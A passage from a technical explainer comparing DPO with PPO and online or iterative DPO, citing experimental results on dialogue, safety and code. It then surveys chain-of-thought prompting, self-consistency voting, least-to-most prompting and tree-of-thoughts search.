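| A policy that also minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities a and b, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

DPO's loss depends on a and b only through their ratio. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.626 both for a policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and for one with 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9. The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero, even if the policy nearly always produces the third response. RLHF rules this out because its best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by finite factors, so a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability.

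The result depends on that zero, but a real language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference model gave the third response a probability of 0.001. If a reward model then scored that response 0.84 points above the first, and the second far below both, the best RLHF policy at β = 0.1 would also write the third response about 90% of the time. Such a reward model fits the single comparison as well as any other. Using a reward model doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is missing data.

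Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object to the counterexample on related grounds, because it allows arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and assumes that the first response always wins, which requires an infinite reward difference. They prove that DPO can fail without these assumptions too. Their analysis depends on coverage, measured by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO's guarantee needs a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, including one that always writes the same response. If that response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the limit would have to exceed 10⁶⁰.

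RLHF needs a coverage bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. It can keep the policy within that distance because it measures the divergence on the policy's own responses. DPO never samples from the policy, so its training doesn't measure this divergence, which can become infinite when coverage is incomplete.

### Whether training reaches the bad policy

Training may never reach a bad policy that minimizes the loss, because it starts at the reference model. The simplest kind of policy stores a separate score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities. For this policy, DPO's gradient raises the score of the first, preferred response, lowers the score of the second, rejected response by the same amount, and leaves the score of the third, unseen response unchanged. In the counterexample, the third response therefore keeps its probability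 of zero, and DPO ends up with the same policy as PPO. If the probabilities start at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, raising the first score by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes them to 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14, so the unseen response becomes less likely.

In a neural network, by contrast, fitting one pair can raise the probability of other responses, as in likelihood displacement. Xu and colleagues tested this on small networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using data that covered only some of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept them rare because its KL penalty applies to any response the policy generates. The experiment confirms that training can move towards responses outside the data, but doesn't show how far a large language model would move.

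### Results on dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks, including an iterative version of DPO that repeatedly trains on newly sampled responses. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 42% of comparisons, preferred DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. Iterative DPO came closer, with GPT-4 preferring its response in 28% of comparisons and PPO's in 36%.

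The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
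| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the same extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra SFT helped DPO because the original SFT model had been trained on quite different text, so the preference pairs were unlike its own outputs. Iterative DPO also started from the model with extra SFT. Fresh samples brought its safety rate level with PPO's, but its responses were still much less helpful.

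The largest differences were in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a model with 34 billion weights wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The evaluation ran them on the public tests in the problem description, then submitted ten to the hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. The DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code.

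This result is limited evidence about reward models, because PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases rather than from a reward model. Ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset rather than from programs the model had written. The fall from 15.2% to zero also looks more like a failed training run than the limit of what DPO can learn.

PPO can fail just as badly when its settings are wrong. On APPS, another set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO lowered the success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, which measure how much better a result was than expected, brought the rate back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%.

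### How much the algorithm matters

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured the separate contributions of the algorithm, the data and the reward model. They started from Tülu 2, a model with 13 billion weights that averaged 56.8 on their tests after SFT. Training it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0, so DPO could clearly improve the model or clearly worsen it, depending on the data.

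On five of the datasets they also trained a reward model on exactly the same pairs and used it for PPO. PPO had the higher average every time, but by only 0.7 points overall. The difference varied by skill:

| Skill | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

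PPO did better than DPO at coding with all five datasets. Its lead in safety comes almost entirely from one of them, the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. With three of the other four, DPO was slightly safer. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of PPO's gain in reasoning.

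Better reward models helped less than expected. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion weights raised the policy's GSM8K score from 53 to 58, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on a test for reward models from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it had a slightly lower average score than before. A developer with mediocre preference data would probably gain more by replacing the data than by switching to PPO.

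### Fresh samples compared with fixed data

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their responses. To separate the two, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss throughout. Their offline runs trained on fixed pairs of responses. In the online runs, the policy generated both responses, and a preference model trained on the fixed pairs chose between them. A larger model, used in place of human judges, labeled the original pairs and evaluated the results.

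At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons. They also reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons:

- **More varied data.** They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. On three of the four datasets this hardly improved on ordinary offline training. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot did.
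- **Better responses.** They made a fixed dataset from the responses of the final online policy, which was very strong. The policy trained on it barely improved on the SFT model.
- **Larger policies.** Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion weights narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. This result and the shuffling test suggest that a pair is most useful when its responses resemble what the policy would currently write. That also fits Geng and colleagues' finding that pairs of responses from much stronger models could make an 8B model worse.

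The benefit of fresh samples also depends on how likely the model already is to write the best responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with rewards based only on length. When the shortest responses earned the most, PPO learned faster if it sampled new responses more often. When responses of average length earned the most, how often it sampled made little difference, because the model was already likely to write good ones.

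For example, suppose that a model usually writes 150 to 250 words and that shorter responses are better. Training on fixed pairs of these responses can move it toward 150 words. New samples from the model might then range from 100 to 200 words, and training on those can move it toward 100. With just the original pairs, it would have to extrapolate to reach 100 words.

### Iterative and online DPO

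DPO can use fresh samples too. The usual procedure is:

1. Have a copy of the current policy, the generator, write several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score the responses with a reward model, and make the highest-scoring one the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If a program can check the answers, pick one correct and one incorrect response at random, and skip prompts where all the answers are right or all are wrong.
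3. Update the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. After s updates, copy the policy's new weights into the generator. The reference model can stay fixed or receive the new weights as well.
5. Return to step 1 with new prompts.

Online DPO updates the generator after every training step (s = 1), so every batch comes from the latest policy. Semi-online DPO updates it less often, and iterative DPO usually updates it only after a full pass through the dataset. Offline DPO never updates it.

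Online DPO again requires a reward model, and it has to generate responses during training, which is slow. It still doesn't need PPO's critic, and each update uses only two responses per prompt.

Song and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less computation, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss, but also samples from the policy to measure and penalize its KL divergence from the reference model. These samples don't need to be scored, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model. On Reddit summaries, it had a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO.

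### Why a separate reward model can help

It is surprising that online training helps when its reward model has learned from the same pairs as DPO. The reward model can label any number of new responses, but those labels contain no new information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO give the same policy under ideal conditions: the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the policy can represent the optimum, and training finds it exactly.

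They then tried to match these conditions in practice by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with the same starting model, human preferences and DPO loss for offline and online DPO. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether the researchers used all the preference data or only a fraction. Online DPO could also improve a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

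Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good response is often easier to recognize than to write. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token according to where it is likely to lead. Suppose that a response consists of an opening, A or B, and an ending. A good ending earns 2 points, a bad one earns 0, and the opening earns nothing. The reference model writes a good ending 10% of the time after A and 60% of the time after B. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of each opening in proportion to

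$$A:\;0.1e^2+0.9=1.64,\qquad B:\;0.6e^2+0.4=4.83$$

It therefore makes B about 2.9 times as likely relative to A, even though neither opening earns any reward. The reward model only has to learn which endings are good. DPO also has to learn the right adjustment for the openings, and a real response requires such an adjustment at every token. Reinforcement learning finds these adjustments by sampling, because responses that begin with B score well more often.

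If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning, online DPO added only about one point to the win rate. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A reward model that had learned this measure perfectly would have to encode the human summaries, so writing one would be no harder than judging one.

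These results support the explanation. But in Razin and colleagues' route puzzle, a model trained with DPO learned to judge routes it couldn't write, which counts against a strong version of the explanation. The difficulty may instead be how much data DPO needs.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares how much preference data the two methods need in a task with two-token responses. The first token's reward depends on only k of the d features that describe it. With n preference pairs, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. If d is 10,000 and k is 100, these are 921/n and 10,000/n, so DPO would need roughly 11 times as many pairs, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from the simple reward because its adjustment for the first token also depends on what the reference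 model tends to write next.

The proof assumes a reward model trained to use few features, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with a GPT-2 model of 774 million weights and between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. When data were scarce, an ordinary reward model was better at scoring responses than DPO's implicit reward.

Even with unlimited data, the methods can differ if a model is too limited to represent what it should learn. Shi and colleagues distinguish four cases:

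| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

Gopalan and colleagues' example, in which DPO made the best response the least likely, belongs in the lower-left cell, where online sampling doesn't always solve the problem. In the upper-right cell, RLHF does worse than DPO because it optimizes for a flawed reward, whereas DPO can fit the preferences directly.

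Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat PPO in the original film-review experiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

### Semi-online DPO compared with GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to train reasoning models, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with several versions of DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems and GPT-4o's judgments on two chat tests.

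| Method | MATH | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO also learned from the model's own responses, scored in the same way, but the model wrote them all before training began. The lower scores of offline DPO therefore come from using old responses rather than from the DPO loss. Neither online DPO nor GRPO is consistently better, and their mathematics scores differ by less than the measurement error.

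In mathematics, the version of the model that wrote the responses could be 100 updates old without any loss of accuracy. This saves time because the model can write responses for many batches in parallel while training continues. In chat, the same delay made training unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates were about three passes through the data.

Online DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. In mathematics, responses could become very short if the reference model stayed fixed. In chat, they grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Mathematics training also made the model's choice of tokens much less varied under both online DPO and GRPO.

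DPO's loss probably wasn't the only cause of its failure on CodeContests, since DPO learned well from mathematics answers that a program had checked. But Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one model, and competition programming is harder than most of the mathematics problems they used.

### When each method does better

Offline DPO is a reasonable choice when the policy already writes good responses fairly often and the preference pairs resemble its own output. It is also the practical choice when a developer lacks the resources to generate responses throughout training. It can beat RLHF when the available reward model is poor, especially if there are many preference pairs.

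Fresh samples are worth generating when the desired behaviour is far from the model's current behaviour, or when the existing pairs come from very different models. They should help most with long responses that are easier to judge than to write, if the reward model or checking program is reliable. If generation is the bottleneck, semi-online DPO can recover most of the benefit, but the developer has to find out how old the responses can be before training becomes unstable.

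The choice between online DPO and reinforcement learning is less clear. Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference when both used fresh samples, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments PPO still did much better than iterative DPO in helpfulness and programming. PPO or GRPO is the safer choice if a developer has a trustworthy reward and can tune the training carefully. Online DPO is easier to fit into limited memory because each update needs only two responses per prompt and no critic.

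## How chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out its steps

Unlike DPO and RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting involves no training. When the prompt contains solved problems with their steps written out, the model tends to write out its own steps before answering a new problem.

### A prompt that shows the working

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduce the method with two word problems. In the exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The two prompts below differ only in the exemplar's answer:

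| Part of the text | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar question | Roger's tennis balls | Roger's tennis balls |
| Exemplar answer | The answer is 11. | He started with 5. Two cans of 3 are 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | The cafeteria's apples | The cafeteria's apples |
| What the model writes | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3. They bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

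The second prompt contains a question followed by working and then the words "The answer is", so the most likely text after the next question has the same form, even though the prompt includes no instruction to reason. When the model writes the number after "The answer is", its own "3 + 6" is already part of the text it uses to calculate the next token. A program then extracts that number and ignores the rest.

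In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had already got models, mostly by fine-tuning, to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" when adding long numbers or predicting a program's output. Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in ordinary language could get models to write out their steps for many kinds of problem, without further training.

### The first experiments

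Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them for four sets of math word problems. A fifth, multiple-choice set had its own four exemplars. The team tested five model families: InstructGPT, OpenAI's programming model Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of these models solved.

| Model | Weights | Exemplars without steps | Exemplars with steps |
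|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| InstructGPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems, with a second model checking its solutions.

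Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often didn't reach an answer. But their results suggest the minimum size is lower, since the 62-billion-weight PaLM tripled its score with the method. The drops in score were mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

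This limit was temporary. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 47.4% of a set of problems from the harder MATH test before Lanchantin and colleagues trained it further in 2025. Small models now write chains of thought even for hard science questions, as in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026). The change probably came from training small models on many more worked solutions than the models of 2022 had seen.

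Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on problems that took several steps. On single-operation problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with both standard and chain-of-thought prompts. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed results on commonsense questions. It raised PaLM's accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two percentage points and InstructGPT lost six.

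The symbolic tasks were artificial puzzles, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name. The examples in the prompt used two-word names. When tested on four-word names, the largest PaLM model solved 63% of the puzzles by writing out its steps and none without doing so.

The team read 100 of LaMDA's chains of thought on GSM8K, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones. The reasoning was sound in all but one or two of the chains with right answers. In one exception, the problem was to find how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat. The model worked out that each group had 12 penguins and gave 12 as its answer, which is correct, but it never subtracted the two groups from 36. Of the chains with wrong answers, 46% needed only a minor correction and 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Using a calculator for the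 arithmetic raised the largest PaLM model's score only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so few of its mistakes were purely arithmetical.

The wording of the exemplars mattered, though less than having steps at all. Three people wrote out the steps for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions, compared with 6.5% without steps. Scores on a puzzle about coin flips varied much more, from 71.4% to 99.6%. Two of the researchers failed to write a working prompt for reversing a list of five items, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

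### Three ablations

An ablation changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Wei and colleagues tried three variations on the exemplars' answers. The table gives LaMDA 137B's scores on GSM8K and on MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems.

| Order of the exemplar's answer | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
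| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

Including the equation to solve accounts for about half of the gain from writing out steps on MAWPS, but none of it on GSM8K, where the difficulty is getting from the story to the equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. When prompted to write only the equation before the answer, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. The expression equals 9, which is the right answer only by coincidence, since the 20 is a number of minutes. When LaMDA wrote out the steps, it found 5 points for the second period and added them to the first 4.

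Every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, which might by itself improve the answer. One test replaced the steps in the exemplars with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The dots made no difference on GSM8K and slightly lowered the score on MAWPS. This rules out the idea that these models benefit from extra tokens whatever the tokens are. A model trained to compute while writing dots might still benefit, but nobody had trained these models to do that.

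The model benefits from writing out steps only if it writes them before the answer, where they can affect it. When the worked examples gave the answer first, the scores were about the same as with no steps. This suggests that the examples do more than remind the model of relevant knowledge from pretraining, since a reminder should help in either order.

The last result was even clearer on the last-letter puzzle, where LaMDA scored 77.5% with the steps first and zero with the answer first.

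### "Let's think step by step"

Writing exemplars takes some work, and they have to suit the task. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a single sentence could often replace them. Their procedure calls the model twice:

1. Put "Let's think step by step" after the question, where the answer would begin. The model continues with its reasoning.
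2. Add that reasoning to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program takes the first number it finds.

The second call is necessary because no example shows the model how to finish. The table gives results for a 2022 version of InstructGPT.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
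| Eight exemplars without steps | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight exemplars with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The sentence worked far better than eight exemplars without steps, but exemplars with steps worked better still. The exemplars have to match the task, however. With exemplars from CommonsenseQA that included steps, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. Starting the answer with "First," scored 77.3%, almost as well as "Let's think step by step." "Let's think" reached 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no phrase, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. A phrase helps if it leads the model to write out steps.

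On CommonsenseQA, the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model often named several options when it failed to narrow them down to one. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take some inference, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from how the researchers extracted the answer. The question-only prompt scored 54.3% when they changed the phrase that asks for the final answer to "The answer is". The gain on MultiArith is real, because the same change hardly affected it.

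### Self-consistency

A model that writes out one chain can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reduce this risk by taking a vote:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample several complete responses instead of always taking the most likely token.
3. Read the final answer off each response and ignore the steps.
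4. Return the most common answer.

For example, in one math problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike ride, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between them. When PaLM always took the most likely token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20 from that.

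The vote estimates how probable each answer a is when all the chains z that could lead to it count together:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$$

Suppose the most likely chain has a probability of 0.3 and leads to 40, two others with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2 lead to 25, and the rest lead to various other numbers. The most likely chain is wrong, but 25 has a total probability of 0.45 and should win the vote.

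With 40 samples per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and Codex's rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length, did no better than counting votes equally. The method needs a program to tell whether answers match, so it suits numerical and multiple-choice questions better than essays.

A small case shows how voting helps. Take five independent samples, each right with probability 0.6, and assume that all the wrong ones give the same wrong answer. The vote is right if at least three samples are:

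$$10(0.6^3)(0.4^2)+5(0.6^4)(0.4)+0.6^5=0.346+0.259+0.078=0.683$$

Five samples raise the accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and 41 would raise it to about 90%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the wrong samples give the same answer. If the wrong answers were all different, two right ones would be enough to win the vote, and five samples would be right at least 91% of the time. By the same logic, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that voting can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time. But if each sample is right 40% of the time and the wrong ones agree, voting over five samples lowers the accuracy to 32%.

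### Why the samples are not independent

The random draws are separate, but all the samples come from the same weights and prompt, so a question that causes an error in one sample is likely to cause errors in the others.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where one wrong answer is tempting. Its average accuracy is still 60%. A vote among five samples is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% of the time on the second, which averages 58%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy slightly, instead of raising it to the 68% calculated for independent samples.

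*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here N is the number of samples and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, 40 are equivalent to 3.1, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than 3.3. The paper tested prompting the model to use different strategies for different samples, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, but this did not work.

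More samples can also reduce accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems given to small models. Wang and colleagues had found that on GSM8K, answers were more often right when more of the samples agreed. On the science problems, however, neither agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens, measured on a few samples, reliably predicted which problems to vote on.

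Newer models may be more prone to this problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Giving more weight to confident answers did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

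### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting works less well when the new problem is longer or harder than the examples in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) splits the work into two stages, each with its own examples. The model first breaks the problem into a list of simpler ones. It then solves them in order, and each prompt includes the earlier subproblems and their answers.

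On the last-letter puzzle, for instance, the model first divides "think, machine, learning" into shorter lists. It solves "think, machine", which gives "ke". The next prompt includes that result, so the model only has to find the last letter of "learning" and add it, which gives "keg". An ordinary chain of thought would start again from "think". With exemplars of two and three words, Codex had the following accuracy:

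| Words in the list | Exemplars without steps | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

The gain was even larger on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On commands that needed long sequences, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 99.7%.

On GSM8K the method barely helped, scoring 62.4% compared with 60.9% for chain of thought. It scored six points higher on problems that needed at least five steps, but two points lower on those that needed only two steps. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed if a person broke them down first. Word lists and SCAN commands are easy to divide, but most of the difficulty in a math problem is often in finding the right parts. The exemplars for the first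 stage also transfer poorly. Those for math problems don't teach a model to break down a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

### Tree of thoughts

In all of these methods, the model can't abandon a bad step and go back to an earlier one. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, added a search that can drop bad steps early. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers using each exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The search works as follows:

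1. Ask the model to propose several possible first equations, and list the numbers that remain after each.
2. Ask the model whether each set of remaining numbers can still reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the choices. Do this three times for each set.
3. Keep the five most promising sets and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from each of these five for the second equation, and again for the third.
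5. Have the model write out the full solution from the best result.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 9% with a vote over 100 chains. The tree search solved 74%, or 45% when it kept only one set at each step. About 60% of the single chains could no longer reach a solution after the first equation, so it makes sense that discarding bad openings helps.

Voting's 9% understates how well sampling many chains can work, because a program can easily check whether an equation equals 24. With that check, 100 chains would yield a correct solution for 49% of the games. The tree search still solves more games than that, which is a fairer comparison.

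For 5 × 5 crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version of the search that follows one line of guesses until it gets stuck and then backtracks. It filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 15.6% for a single chain of thought, and solved four of 20 puzzles. How well the search works depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles, mostly because it proposed worse equations. Researchers later used the results of such searches as training data.

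### The cost in tokens

All these methods make the model write more. Yao and colleagues recorded the cost of each Game of 24 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices:

| Method | Tokens written per game | Cost per game | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers, best one counts | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33% |
| 100 chains of thought, best one counts | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% |

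A direct answer took about 18 tokens, a chain of thought took 67, and a tree search took as many tokens as 82 chains of thought. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the search visited about 70 points in the tree per game and called the model four times at each, for a total of about 280 calls.

With self-consistency, the model writes a full chain for each sample, so 40 samples of 100 tokens each take 4,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which usually gives most of the benefit. Least-to-most prompting needs one call to break the problem down and another for each part, and the prompts get longer because each one includes the earlier answers.

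The extra tokens used by tree search improve accuracy only a little when a single chain of thought already works well. On 100 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 scored 86% with one chain and 90% with a small tree search, in which it wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five solutions and voted again.

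## Why written steps help, and on which tasks

Writing out steps gives a model no new facts about a problem, so it isn't obvious why it should help. Researchers explain the benefit partly by how much computation a model can do before it writes a token, and partly by what its training data or prompt contained. These explanations also suggest on which tasks written steps should make no difference.

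### A fixed amount of work per token

Nearly all chatbots use a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. Each layer updates the representation of every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. The top layer's output determines the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

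Suppose that a coin starts heads up and ten people in turn either flip it over or leave it alone.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | flip | leave | flip | flip | leave | flip | leave | leave | flip | flip |
| Coin | tails | tails | heads | tails | tails | heads | heads | heads | tails | heads |

To write each entry in the bottom row, a model needs only the coin's last position and the next action. Each word it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so every layer, starting from the lowest, can use the result. A model that answers at once has to get from the ten actions to "heads" in a single pass, in which a result from a high layer can't go back to a lower one. If each layer could apply only one action, the model would need ten layers here, and a hundred layers for a hundred people.

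The coin problem has a shortcut, however, because only the number of flips matters. Six is even, so the coin ends heads up. Transformers can count many tokens in parallel, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a single layer is enough for this kind of problem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

Counting doesn't work when the order of the actions matters. Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups. If someone swaps the first and second cups and then the second and third, the ball ends up in the third position. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in the second. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, the models mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing among five positions. Models that wrote the result after each rearrangement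 solved the task.

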